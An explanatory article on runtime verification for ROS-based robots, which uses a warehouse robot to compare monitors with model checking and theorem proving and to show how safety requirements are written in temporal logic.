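# Runtime verification for robots: why checking before deployment falls short and what monitoring adds

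## Runtime verification and the software of a robot

Runtime verification means checking one execution of a system, live or from a log, against a formally stated requirement. It belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical logic to establish whether hardware and software behave correctly. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) presents it as a lightweight complement to older techniques such as model checking and testing. In model checking, a tool automatically explores every state that a model of the system can reach. In testing, engineers typically feed the system chosen inputs and compare the outputs with their predictions. A runtime check examines what the real system did, without needing a model or chosen inputs, and its result holds only for that execution.

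In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues list runtime monitoring, trace analysis and dynamic analysis as other names for the field, and note that researchers disagree on how monitoring differs from verification. The basic arrangement is much the same under each name. A program called the monitor reads a stream of events from the running system and returns a verdict on whether the system meets a requirement. In a robot, many of these events already exist as messages between parts of the software.

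### A warehouse robot and two requirements

Take a warehouse robot with a wheeled base and an arm. It drives to a shelf, picks up a box and carries it to a packing station. Its top speed is 1.5 m/s and it brakes at 1 m/s². Its engineers have to assure two things:

- Requirement A: a driving goal may start only when the arm is folded.
- Requirement B: when a person comes within 2 m, the robot's speed must fall to 0.3 m/s or less within 1.5 s.

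Requirement A is about the order of events. An extended arm may make the robot wider than its route planner assumes, and it can block the laser scanner. Requirement B is about measured quantities and a deadline. Slowing from 1.5 to 0.3 m/s at 1 m/s² takes 1.2 s, which leaves 0.3 s to capture a camera frame, detect a person in it, decide to slow down, and pass the messages between these steps before the brakes act. The robot covers 1.08 m while braking, and up to 0.45 m more if it spends the whole 0.3 s at top speed. It can therefore meet requirement B and still end up 47 cm from a person who never moved.

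The robot is invented, but it closely resembles the one in *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026), a simulated Husky A200 base carrying a Kinova Gen3 Lite arm. One of the paper's safety rules is nearly identical to requirement A and permits navigation only when the arm is folded close to the body or in a compact carrying pose.

### Nodes, topics, services and actions

Several programs together run such a robot. Most research robots, and many industrial ones, use the Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software that links a robot's programs by messages. Despite its name, ROS does not schedule processes as an ordinary operating system does. ROS developers call each program a node. The Open Source Robotics Foundation's *ROS Concepts and Design Patterns* describes a simple robot that chases a red ball. A camera driver publishes images, a second node finds the ball in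 them, a third works out which way to steer, and a fourth turns the steering direction into instructions for the wheel motors. Each node receives and sends data in a standard format, so a developer can replace the camera without changing the other three nodes.

The warehouse robot has the same structure, with more nodes. Drivers read the laser scanner, the camera and the joint sensors, and a detector looks for people. For planning, the robot uses two standard packages, Nav2 to find a route for the base and MoveIt 2 to plan the arm's movements. A third package, ros2_control, handles low-level motor control. A task manager above these decides which box to fetch next. Requirement A is needed because Nav2 and MoveIt 2 work independently. As Paltrinieri and Ferrando observe of their own robot, Nav2 does not determine whether the arm is in a safe position for driving, and MoveIt 2 does not determine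 whether an arm movement is safe while the base is moving.

Nodes communicate in three ways.

A topic is a named channel for a continuous stream of data. Any number of nodes may publish on it, and every node that subscribes receives every message. For example, ros2_control publishes the arm's joint angles on a topic named /joint_states. One message from the warehouse robot might hold the time 12.40 s, the joint names shoulder, elbow and wrist, and the positions 0.02, 0.01 and 0.00 radians. The message can also include each joint's velocity and effort. According to the ROS documentation's *JointState* page, all the values in one message must come from the same instant, so a monitor doesn't have to assemble a pose from readings taken at different times.

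In a service, a client node sends a request and a server node returns one response. According to the ROS documentation's *Services* page, the response should come quickly because the client is generally waiting for it. To switch on the arm's motors, for example, the task manager could use the standard format in the ROS documentation's *SetBool* definition. It would send the value "true" and receive a true-or-false value showing whether the request succeeded, with a line of text such as "arm motors enabled".

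An action is for work that takes time, such as driving across a warehouse. The client sends a goal, which the server accepts or rejects. If the server accepts the goal, it sends feedback during the work and a result at the end. The client can cancel the goal. Clearpath Robotics' tutorial *Nav2 ROS Actions* gives an example in a simulated warehouse. The goal message contains a position on the map (x = 1.39 m, y = 22.07 m, near the left wall) and a direction to face. A feedback message 213 s into the drive shows the robot about half a metre from that point, with an estimated 3.7 s to go. The result is error code 0 and the status "succeeded".

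ROS 2, the current generation of the software, builds every action from three services (submit a goal, fetch the result, cancel) and two topics (feedback and status). A unique identifier in the messages ties them to their goal. Developers can usually ignore these details, but the author of a monitor needs them because an event such as "a driving goal starts" has to correspond to a particular message on one of those five channels.

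### One trace, judged by hand

Bartocci and colleagues define an event as any kind of observation about the system, such as a joint reading, a goal request or a person crossing the 2 m line. A trace is the time-ordered sequence of events from one run. A property is a requirement written precisely enough for a program to decide whether a trace meets it. Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor as a device that "reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". The verdict can be satisfied, violated or not yet decided.

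Requirement A is not yet a property because "folded" and "start" are not precisely defined. The robot's messages have no "folded" value, so the monitor has to compute it from the joint angles, using a rule that the engineer supplies. For example, the arm could count as folded when every joint is within 0.05 radians of its resting angle of zero. A true-or-false statement like this, computed from robot data, is called a predicate. "Start" could mean the moment when the task manager requests the goal or the moment when Nav2 accepts it. Paltrinieri and Ferrando use the request in their version of the rule. This is the better choice if the engineer may later want to stop the goal, because Nav2 has not received it yet.

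After those two decisions, anyone can do the monitor's job by hand. The trace below leaves out most of the joint readings, which in practice arrive many times a second.

| Time (s) | Event | Arm folded? | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Joint angles 0.02, 0.01, 0.00 | yes | not yet decided |
| 0.4 | Request: drive to the shelf | yes | not yet decided |
| 0.5 | Nav2 accepts the goal | yes | not yet decided |
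| 21.3 | Result: succeeded | yes | not yet decided |
| 24.0 | Joint angles 0.90, 1.20, 0.30 | no | not yet decided |
| 26.5 | Request: drive to the packing station | no | violated |

The monitor only needs to store whether the arm was folded at the last reading. It updates this value when new joint angles arrive and checks it when a driving request is made. At 0.4 s the arm is folded, so the monitor reports no violation. At 26.5 s the task manager requests the next drive while the arm is still reaching into the shelf, and the monitor reports a violation.

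No joint reading arrives at exactly 26.5 s, so the monitor uses an older one. If a monitor observes no request at some instant, it concludes that there was none, but if it observes no joint angles, it concludes that the arm is still where it was at the last reading. Kannan, Kim and colleagues built the specification language in *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework* around this difference. The conclusion about the arm is reliable only if readings arrive often enough.

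The verdict column never shows "satisfied", because the next request may break the rule even if the robot has complied so far. A violation is final, so folding the arm at 27 s does not change the verdict.

Requirement A restricts only the start of a drive. If the arm had unfolded at 10 s, in the middle of the first drive, the monitor would have reported nothing. A run with no violation of A may therefore still include driving with the arm out. Paltrinieri and Ferrando cover that case with a separate rule, which rejects new arm movements while a driving goal is active.

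### Checking a log, watching live, blocking messages

The same monitor can do its work at different moments, with very different consequences for the robot.

In offline monitoring, the robot records its messages and the monitor reads the log afterwards. ROS 2 has a recording command for this, which adds one more subscriber without interrupting the flow of data to other nodes, according to the ROS documentation's *Topics* page. The analysis has no time limit and can run backwards through the log. But it comes too late to stop the robot from setting off at 26.5 s with its arm in the shelf, which the engineer learns about only that evening.

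In online monitoring, the monitor receives each event as it happens and raises the alarm at 26.5 s. It has to process the trace piece by piece, quickly enough not to burden the robot. But an alarm alone does not stop the robot. If an online monitor in the ROSMonitoring software only logs, it publishes a warning while the offending message continues to its destination (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *ROSMonitoring 2.0*). Nav2 then gets the goal and the robot moves off, unless another node reacts to the warning in time.

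A blocking monitor sits between sender and receiver and holds each message until it reaches a verdict. One of the first for ROS kept the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle, from shooting itself with its paintball gun. Huang, Erdogan and colleagues (2014), in *ROSRV*, wrote this monitor to read the tilt of the gun turret from the joint angles and drop any trigger message that arrives while the angle is unsafe. Requirement A has the same form, but applies to a driving goal instead of a trigger message. Because a driving goal is sent as an action, dropping the message is not enough, as the client would keep waiting for a reply. The monitor has to reply in Nav2's place that the goal is rejected.

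Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested this kind of blocking on their simulated robot. They sent it on a five-metre drive with the arm folded and requested an arm movement on the way. The arm moved during the drive when there was no monitor, but with the monitor it stayed still and the base continued to its destination. In a second scenario, the robot was carrying a box and received a request to open the gripper two metres into the drive. It dropped the box without the monitor and kept hold of it with the monitor. Both drives began with the arm in a permitted pose, so neither scenario tested a refusal under the rule that resembles requirement A, such as refusing a request to drive with the arm extended (the last line of the table above). The monitor uses the same mechanism to reject goals under all three rules, so there is little reason to expect a different outcome in that case.

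Blocking suits requirement A because a single message violates it. It doesn't work for requirement B, which the robot violates by still going too fast when the 1.5 s run out, because there is no message to block at that moment. The monitor also needs its own clock to detect this violation reliably. Kannan and colleagues point out that a monitor that relies only on the timestamps of incoming messages will never detect a missed deadline if the messages stop.

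### From Java programs to ROS 2 actions

People were checking the traces of running programs long before the practice was called runtime verification. Kannan and colleagues began the Monitoring and Checking project in 1997 to give it a formal basis. They presented a tool for Java programs in 2001 at the first workshop on runtime verification, from which a research community of that name grew. *An Overview of the Runtime Verification Tool Java PathExplorer* (Havelund and Rosu, 2002) describes a similar tool, developed at about the same time, that checks Java programs against properties in temporal logic, a notation for requirements about order and time. Rosu also co-developed ROSRV, which brought runtime verification to ROS in 2014. ROSRV remained tied to one release of ROS, whose support ended that same year, and this was a main reason for developing its successor. *ROSMonitoring* (Ferrando,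 Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) presents a framework that works across several releases and lets the user choose the specification language, though it could initially monitor only topics. Version 2.0 added services in 2024, along with a way to put messages from different topics back into the order in which nodes had published them. In November 2026, Paltrinieri and Ferrando added support for actions, so that the framework can follow a goal from request to result across all of the action's five channels.

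## Deciding what can be proved before deployment

A monitor for requirement A checks only the current run. An engineer would rather know before deployment that no run can break the rule. Two design-time verification techniques, model checking and theorem proving, can prove this. Both work on a mathematical description of the robot, and both become difficult to apply as that description grows to cover the whole robot.

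### What a model checker and a theorem prover establish

Model checking starts from a transition system. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) define this in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* as a set of states, a set of actions, the transitions that the actions allow between states, the possible starting states, and a label for each state that lists the predicates true there. For requirement A, a small model might give the task manager five states (idle, picking, folding, ready, driving) and the arm three (folded, moving, extended), which makes 15 combinations.

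The tool begins at the starting state, idle with the arm folded. It works out every state that one step can lead to, then every state one step beyond those, and keeps a record so that it explores no state twice. It stops when it finds no new states. If the manager never enters "driving" with the arm out, requirement A holds in the model for every order of events and for runs of any length. Otherwise the tool prints a counterexample, which is the path that led to the bad state. Suppose the programmer gave the folding step a ten-second timeout, after which the manager moves on to "ready" whether or not the arm has folded. In the counterexample, the robot picks up the box and begins to fold its arm, the arm jams, the step times out, and the robot drives with the arm out. Testing might take months to reveal this fault, because the arm would have to jam while folding.

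Theorem proving reaches the same kind of conclusion without visiting the states. The engineer looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no transition can make false. By induction, it is then true in every reachable state. Requirement A is too weak to be the invariant because it allows the manager to be "ready" with the arm half folded, one step before the violation. The engineer has to strengthen it by requiring that the arm be folded whenever the manager is ready and that it unfold only while the manager is picking. Proof software then checks each logical step. The result covers a warehouse with any number of shelves, but somebody has to find the invariant, which model checking doesn't require.

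### State explosion

A joint state specifies the state of every component at once, so a model with ten components of 20 states each has 20¹⁰ joint states, or about 10¹³. At a million states per second, a tool needs 118 days to visit them all. Adding two more components multiplies the number of joint states by 400 and lengthens the search to about 130 years. This growth is called state explosion. A computer 400 times as fast would only offset the two added components.

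The calculation overstates the difficulty in one respect, because a real system never reaches many of its joint states and a tool need not check the rest one by one. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) describes symbolic model checking, in which one formula represents a whole set of states. The formula "the arm is folded", for example, covers every combination of states of the other nine components. Such methods have made it practical to check much larger models, but the formulas can grow exponentially in the worst case.

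The calculation is generous in another respect, because a million states per second is fast for a model that includes timing. Ingrand (2024), in *Proskill*, model-checked the mission program of a survey drone, which is only the top layer of the drone's software. The program has six commands, such as take-off and landing, and seven variables, such as the battery level, which together allow 1,440 combinations of values. The tool also had to track how far each command had got, what two parallel branches of the program were doing, and how much time had passed. It produced 1,545,614,784 classes, each grouping states that differ only in their exact timing. The search took 112 hours and 17 minutes on one processor of a server, or fewer than 4,000 classes per second. At that rate, the ten-component example would take 85 years. Ingrand answered every standard question about the program, but names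 state explosion as the limiting factor.

Adding one component to a robot's software can make model checking infeasible. In *Formal Verification of Real-Time Autonomous Robots*, Foughali and Zuepke describe a quadcopter whose flight software has five components. Model checking worked for hovering, which needs four of them. Adding the fifth, which computes intermediate goals for navigation, increased the model to eight tasks and more than 80 short pieces of code, which state-of-the-art tools could not handle.

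### Motion, neural networks and the warehouse floor

Requirement B would be hard to prove even with few components, because speed and distance change continuously while the decision to brake is discrete. A hybrid automaton describes both. It has a finite number of modes, such as "cruise" and "slow", and in each mode equations determine how the continuous variables change. The basic question is reachability, or whether the automaton can ever enter a given bad state. This is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, meaning no algorithm can answer correctly for every one of them, however long it runs.

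In 1995 Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya established where the boundary lies. An algorithm exists if the automaton meets these conditions:

- In each mode, every variable changes at a rate between two constants.
- Every test or reset concerns one variable at a time and uses only constants.
- Whenever a change of mode alters a variable's rate, the variable resets.

Without the reset condition, the problem is undecidable even if all variables except one are ordinary clocks and the remaining one only switches between two rates. The warehouse robot violates this condition because its position changes at 1.5 m/s in cruise mode and 0.3 m/s in slow mode, and a robot cannot jump to a preset position when it changes mode. For timed automata, a common choice for robot software, the problem is decidable because their only continuous variables are clocks that all run at the same rate. They suit deadlines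 well, but can include "braking takes 1.2 s" only as an assumption.

The theorem concerns a method that works for every automaton, but an engineer can still prove things about one particular robot. For the braking part of requirement B, the school algebra behind the 1.2 s is a sufficient proof. For harder cases, engineers can use theorem provers built for hybrid systems. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists proofs of this kind for the navigation of a ground vehicle and for the control algorithms of surgical robots. All such proofs rely on assumptions about the physics. If dust on the floor reduces the robot's braking to 0.8 m/s², slowing down takes the full 1.5 s and no software can meet requirement B.

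The robot's person detector is a neural network, which needs its own verification tools. A network verifier takes a set of inputs, such as every image that differs from one photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and tries to prove that the output meets some condition for all of them. Many verifiers calculate upper and lower bounds on each neuron's input, layer by layer. The most common type of neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. If the bounds allow both signs and the result is too loose to prove the condition, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one for each sign, and calculates again. The number of cases can explode here too, since fifty undecided neurons can produce 2⁵⁰ of them, or about 10¹⁵.

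Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on an annual competition. Each tool ran on a single cloud machine, with a limit of six hours for each set of related problems. The networks ranged from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. There is no fixed maximum size for a network that can be verified. The difficulty depends on how many neurons stay undecided, which increases with both the size of the network and the range of inputs. A verifier may therefore succeed on a large network when the image can change only slightly, and fail on a much smaller one when the inputs vary widely. The organisers still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

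For the warehouse robot, the main difficulty is specifying the range of inputs. Nobody can write "this image contains a person" as a condition on pixels, so a verifier can only prove that the detector's answer stays the same under small changes to particular photographs. The proof doesn't cover a worker crouching behind a pallet if none of the photographs resembles that scene. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), lists defining properties such as "avoid collisions with pedestrians" among the open challenges for systems that learn.

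The model also has to include the robot's surroundings. Ingrand added a process that can produce any event at any time, so the battery may become critical during take-off or localisation may fail twice in a row. This covers every real sequence of the listed events, along with many that could never happen. A user can restrict the process to get a smaller model, but then the proof depends on the restriction. If the proof assumes that people in the warehouse walk at no more than 1.6 m/s, it doesn't cover someone who runs. Even the most permissive model contains only events that somebody thought of. If it has no event for a pallet that sticks out above the plane of the laser scanner, the model checker will never check that case.

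### The engineer's resources and the robot's

Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues say that robots are hard to verify fully at design time because of "resource limitations and system complexity." They may mean the engineer's resources or the robot's, and the difference matters.

Ingrand's search ran for almost five days on a server, so a better computer on board the drone would not have shortened it. More server time, more memory, a better algorithm or more experts would help. Dal Zilio, Hladik and colleagues (2023), in *A formal toolchain for offline and run-time verification of robotic systems*, describe the skills that formal methods demand as "quite high and rare".

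A robot's own computer can also cause its software to miss deadlines. Size, weight and power constraints limit Foughali and Zuepke's quadcopter to four processor cores for its eight tasks, so a task may be late because other tasks are occupying the cores.

ROS 2 adds delays of its own. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the executor, the part of ROS 2 that runs a node's functions when messages arrive or timers expire. The default executor collects a batch of ready functions, runs them one at a time to completion, and only then looks for new ones. A message that arrives just after a batch forms waits for the whole batch to finish, and the executor can skip timer functions altogether. If the function that handles warnings about people shares an executor with a route calculation that takes 250 ms, waiting alone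 can use up most of the 0.3 s that requirement B leaves before braking.

Both limits apply when an engineer wants to prove that the software is fast enough on the actual hardware. The model must then include the scheduler and the number of cores, which makes it even larger. *Formal Verification of Complex Robotic Systems on Resource-Constrained Platforms* describes such a model-checking experiment on a quadcopter's flight controller. For the full navigation software, Foughali and Zuepke found that models with schedulers did not scale. They calculated worst-case response times for the critical tasks by a separate method and checked the other properties with statistical model checking, which samples runs of the model and gives a probability instead of a definite answer.

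### All behaviours of a model, or one trace of the robot

The difference between proving and monitoring has an exact form. Write L(M) for the set of all traces that a model M can produce, and L(φ) for the set of all traces that satisfy a property φ. Static verification asks whether

L(M) ⊆ L(φ),

that is, whether every trace of the model satisfies the property. This is the language inclusion problem. A monitor has a single observed trace w and asks whether

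w ∈ L(φ).

Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues call this word inclusion.

For nondeterministic finite automata, in which one event can lead to several possible next states, language inclusion is typically PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, here the automata. Every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, because a trace violates the property only if every path through the property's automaton fails to accept it. The tool therefore has to track sets of states, and an automaton with 30 states has about a billion such sets. State explosion adds to the difficulty, because M is already the product of all the robot's components.

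Word inclusion takes time polynomial in the length of the trace. The monitor for requirement A does a fixed amount of work for each event, so a log ten times as long takes ten times as long to check. In *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS*, a research preview, Yang and Holvoet (2022) plan to use one decision-making program for both static and runtime checking. The static version generates the program's entire state space from a user-supplied description. The runtime version reads the current situation from the sensors, then generates and checks only the next state.

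A proof covers runs that have not happened yet, but it applies only to M, which leaves out details of the real robot. A monitor receives events from the real robot, with its worn brakes and undiscovered bugs, but its verdict covers only the trace so far. The trace is also a reduced description of the robot. The monitor for requirement A receives only three joint angles, so if a bent bracket makes the arm stick out while all three read zero, it will report no violation.

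### Faults that an abstraction hides or invents

Foughali, Berthomieu and colleagues (2016), in *Model Checking Real-Time Properties on the Functional Layer of Autonomous Robots*, found a hidden fault while checking the navigation software of Mana, a wheeled robot. The software's four modules drive the motors, read the laser, build a map and plan the motion. Each module runs periodic tasks, which should finish before their next period begins. When the team checked the modules one at a time, every task finished on time. The largest of these checks covered 10,857,940 classes in about 18 minutes. When they checked the four modules together, every task except the motion planner's overran its period.

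The explanation is that the modules share data, so one may have to wait while another is writing, and a model of a single module leaves out these waits. The team then proved that no task waits forever, and found that doubling one task's period stopped it from overrunning. However, their combined model is also simplified, because it gives every task its own processor core, and the team acknowledges that robots seldom have that many.

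Mana's planning task can also illustrate a false alarm. Its main steps take at most 50 ms to start, 50 ms to read the map and position, 200 ms to compute a speed, and 50 ms for each of three possible last steps. A crude model might add all of these, giving 450 ms in every period. But each run takes only one of the last steps, so the true maximum is 350 ms, leaving aside waits for shared data. Both figures fit within the actual period of 500 ms. If the engineer shortened the period to 400 ms, the crude model would predict an overrun that could not occur. Foughali and Zuepke reject such sums for their quadcopter because they would probably rule out schedules that work.

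If a model permits everything the robot can do, and more, a verification tool may report faults that the robot doesn't have, but it cannot miss any that the model would otherwise reveal. The engineer can therefore rely on the result when the tool finds no violation. The tool may miss faults if the model omits something the robot can do. Most robot models permit too much in some respects and too little in others. For instance, they let the battery fail at any moment but assume that the brakes never fail.

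Network verifiers have a gap of this kind too, because many of them assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on rounded numbers. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as right. The 2026 rules require the input to meet the conditions exactly. If the output meets them only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on the numerical details of the computer that runs the network.

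### Monitoring where model checking failed

*Runtime Verification of Timed Properties in Autonomous Robots* describes a switch from model checking to runtime verification. The researchers built an automatic translator from GenoM3, a framework for writing robot software, into BIP, a formal language with real-time clocks. The models from a real application were too large to model-check, so the researchers ran them on a Robotnik robot, with an engine that checked timed properties during operation and reacted to violations. They report that this worked well for properties in which the time between two events matters, as it does in requirement B. But the checks covered only the runs that the robot made, and a rare combination of events that model checking would have uncovered may not have occurred in them.

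Ingrand used the same formal model of a drone for model checking and runtime verification, which allows a closer comparison. The 112-hour search covered everything the mission program could do. In flight, an engine executed the model on the drone at 100 Hz and checked, among other things, whether commands took too long and whether variables changed in forbidden ways. The engine needed only the current state at each step. Ingrand also considered merging this model with an existing one of the drone's lower-level software. Model checking the merged model was unlikely to work, since each model was already hard to analyse alone, but executing it at runtime was feasible. One engine would run the lower level at 10 kHz and another would run the mission program at 100 Hz.

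### What small proofs achieve, and whether AI makes proof cheap

These failures concern whole robots or large parts of them. Smaller parts can be verified, and the results can be precise. Foughali and colleagues proved that whenever Mana receives a stop request during a navigation run, the service that drives the motors ends within 72 ms. The tool found a counterexample for 71 ms, so the bound is tight to the millisecond in the model. The search took about three minutes on a mid-range computer with 8 GB of memory. At 2 m/s, the robot covers 14 cm in those 72 ms, before it begins to slow down. The same bound on the warehouse robot would use about a quarter of the 0.3 s that requirement B allows before braking.

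Tests can easily miss bugs that a proof of this kind would find. Foughali and Zuepke recall that Alice, an autonomous vehicle in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, was disqualified because of a software bug that had never shown up in thousands of hours of simulation and more than 450 km of driving. A component that is small enough to prove is therefore worth proving, even if it will also be monitored.

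Writing proofs may also come to require much less human labour. Proof software checks every step, so a proof that passes is equally reliable whether an expert or a language model wrote it, and AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs in mathematics. For robots, this matters most in theorem proving, where experts spend time searching for invariants. An invariant covers any number of states without listing them, so if invariants became easy to find, both state explosion and the shortage of experts would be weaker reasons to doubt that robots can be verified before deployment. Engineers would also have time to repeat a proof after every software update, and to prove properties of the actual code instead of a simplified model.

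Proofs about the code would narrow the gap between model and robot on the software side. Ingrand narrows it by having the drone execute the verified model, so there is no separate mission program that could differ from it. But the model calls ordinary C and C++ functions to make the drone take off or land, and the proof doesn't cover those. Making proofs easier to produce helps very little beyond the software. A proof can't establish that the brakes deliver 1 m/s² on this floor, or that the detector will recognise a worker in a dark jacket, so it has to assume both. Somebody also has to check that the theorem expresses the intended requirement. If "folded" is defined wrongly, a valid proof of requirement A may not show that the robot meets it.

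### Sorting the requirements

Farrell and colleagues suggest rating a system on characteristics such as the openness of its environment and the complexity of its perception, rating verification techniques on the same scale, and looking for a match. They present their own ratings, from 0 to 5, as subjective. This helps with a first choice, but a single requirement often has parts of very different kinds. Requirement B involves a neural network, a message queue and a set of brakes. It is better to split each requirement first and then to sort the parts by what they depend on:

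1. Prove a part that depends only on software, if a tool can cover the model and the model includes everything that could change the answer.
2. Test a part that depends on physical properties or a learned component, if engineers can reproduce the conditions of use.
3. Monitor a part that may change after deployment, or that a proof or test took for granted, if the robot's data can reveal the problem in time to act.

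Some parts need more than one treatment. For the warehouse robot, the result might look like this:

| Part of the requirement | What it depends on | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A: the task manager requests a drive only after the arm reports that it is folded | A few dozen software states | Prove |
| A: an arm within 0.05 radians of rest is narrow enough and clear of the laser | Geometry, joint sensors | Test |
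| A: the arm is folded at every driving request, from any node | All software on the robot, including later additions | Monitor and block |
| B: a slow-down command reaches the motors within a fixed time | Software, scheduler, processor cores | Prove if the model can include the cores; otherwise test and monitor |
| B: slowing from 1.5 to 0.3 m/s takes at most 1.2 s | Brakes, load, floor | Test with the heaviest load; monitor for wear |
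| B: the detector recognises a person within 2 m | Neural network, lighting, clothing | Test and monitor |
| B: speed is 0.3 m/s or less 1.5 s after a detection | All of the above | Monitor |

The monitor for requirement A is still useful after a successful proof, because the proof covers only the task manager and other nodes can also send driving goals to Nav2. An operator's tablet might do so, or a package installed later. Monitoring can also check the assumptions behind a proof. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) applies this approach to collision avoidance.

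The monitor in the last row of the table has two weaknesses. It starts timing only when the detector reports a person, so it doesn't work if the detector misses someone, which is why the detector has its own row. It also raises the alarm late, because after 1.5 s the robot is already too fast and too close. A better monitor would check after 0.3 s whether the robot has begun to brake, and so raise the alarm 1.2 s earlier.

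When a part fails all three tests, the engineer has to change the robot. If the worst floor in the warehouse allows braking at only 0.8 m/s², the robot can lose 0.96 m/s in the 1.2 s available, and its top speed has to come down from 1.5 to 1.26 m/s.

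## Writing a property and turning it into a monitor

To monitor requirement A, an engineer must first write it in a notation that a program can evaluate. The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about order to "and", "or", "not" and "implies". LTL treats a trace as a sequence of steps, each labeled with the predicates that are true at that step. In the table, p and q stand for predicates or longer formulas.

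| Formula | Read as | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| □p | always p | p is true at that step and at every later one |
| ◇p | eventually p | p is true at that step or at some later one |
| ○p | next p | p is true at the following step |
| p U q | p until q | q is true at that step or some later one, and p is true at every step before then |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. Requirement A becomes

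□(drive → folded),

where "drive" is true at any step in which a node requests a driving goal. An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so a step without a driving request cannot violate the rule. Paltrinieri and Ferrando write their own rule in the same form, with two permitted poses: □(nav_request → (arm_stowed ∨ arm_carry)). The □ is essential. Without it, the formula would apply only to the first step, which is usually a joint reading with no request, and nearly every run would pass.

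"Until" can require more than the engineer intended. Suppose the robot must not drive until it has found its position on the map. The formula ¬drive U localised rules out early driving, but it also requires the robot to find its position eventually. A robot that stays in its charging bay all day with its laser covered would violate the formula.

Past-time operators avoid this. "Once p", written ◆p, means that p is true now or was true at some earlier step. The formula □(drive → ◆localised) restricts the driving requests and requires nothing of a parked robot. Another past-time operator, "p since q" (p S q), means that q was true at some step up to now and p has been true at every step after it. It would allow an engineer to write requirement A for an arm without joint sensors, whose driver only reports when it finishes folding and when it starts to unfold:

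□(drive → (¬unfold S fold)).

The arm counts as folded if a "fold" message has arrived and no "unfold" message has followed it.

### Requirement B needs a clock

LTL counts steps, not seconds. If each message is a step, "next" may mean two milliseconds later or two minutes later. Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured signals over continuous time. Its predicates compare a quantity with a threshold, and its temporal operators carry an interval in seconds. With d for the distance to the nearest detected person in metres and v for the robot's speed in m/s, requirement B becomes

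□(d ≤ 2 → ◇[0, 1.5] v ≤ 0.3).

Whenever a person is within 2 m, the speed must be 0.3 m/s or less at some moment in the next 1.5 s.

This permits behaviour that the engineer probably wanted to forbid. If the robot can accelerate as hard as it brakes, it can slow to 0.3 m/s, speed up for 0.75 s to 1.05 m/s, brake for 0.75 s and start again, all beside the same person and without a violation. To make the robot stay slow, the engineer can use "historically" (■), the past-time counterpart of "always":

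□(■[0, 1.5] d ≤ 2 → v ≤ 0.3).

If a person has been within 2 m for the whole of the last 1.5 s, the speed must now be 0.3 m/s or less. This rules out the repeated sprints, but if the detector misses the person in one frame every second, the condition is never met and the formula allows the robot to drive past at full speed. The first formula catches that case. The English sentence could mean either formula, and monitoring both covers more cases than monitoring one.

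### From joint angles to "folded"

In Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor, the function abstract_message() computes the predicates from the robot's messages. It recognises requests to drive, move the arm or open the gripper, and compares the joint positions with the two permitted poses. Some predicates, such as nav_request, are true for only one step. Others need memory. For example, navigation_active becomes true when Nav2 accepts a goal and stays true until Nav2 reports that the goal has ended.

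A mistyped threshold makes a monitor check the wrong requirement, even if the formula and the program that evaluates it are correct. On the warehouse robot, the arm counts as folded when every joint is within 0.05 radians of zero. If the folded arm is 0.6 m long and lies flat along the robot's side, turning the shoulder by 0.05 radians moves the far end out by 3 cm, which is harmless. If somebody types 0.5 instead, the shoulder can turn far enough to move the end out by 29 cm without the monitor reporting a violation. A mistake in units can be worse. An engineer who means three degrees and types 3 has set a limit of 3 radians, or 172 degrees, which many joints cannot exceed. A threshold that is too small is easier to notice. With a threshold of 0.005 and sensor noise of 0.01 radians, the monitor would report violations during legitimate drives on the first day.

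A proof cannot reveal such a mistake, so the engineer has to put the real arm in a range of poses, measure how far it sticks out, and compare each measurement with the predicate's value. The predicate d ≤ 2 is harder to check, because a neural network must first find the person in a camera image.

### What a finite trace can decide

LTL defines truth for infinite traces, but a monitor has only the events so far. The standard solution is to consider every way in which the trace could continue. After a finite trace, the verdict on a property is:

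- satisfied, if every infinite continuation satisfies the property;
- violated, if every infinite continuation violates it;
- not yet decided, in all other cases.

The first two verdicts are permanent, because every continuation of a longer trace also continues the shorter one. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) treats the third case as the absence of a truth value rather than a third truth value. "Every continuation" includes sequences of events that the robot could never produce, and a monitor with a model of the robot could rule some of them out and reach a verdict sooner.

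The form of a property determines which verdicts are possible. Here and in the table, p and q are predicates that may be true or false at any step. A single step where p is false refutes "always p", but no finite trace can confirm it, since p may be false at the next step. A single step where p is true confirms "eventually p", but no finite trace can refute it, since p may still become true later.

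| Property | Example | Can the monitor report "violated"? | Can it report "satisfied"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| □p | The battery always stays above 10% | yes | no |
| ◇p | The robot eventually reaches the shelf | no | yes |
| p U q | The gripper stays closed until the robot arrives | yes | yes |
| □◇p | The robot returns to its charger again and again | no | no |
| □(p → ◇q) | Every driving goal eventually gets a result | no | no |

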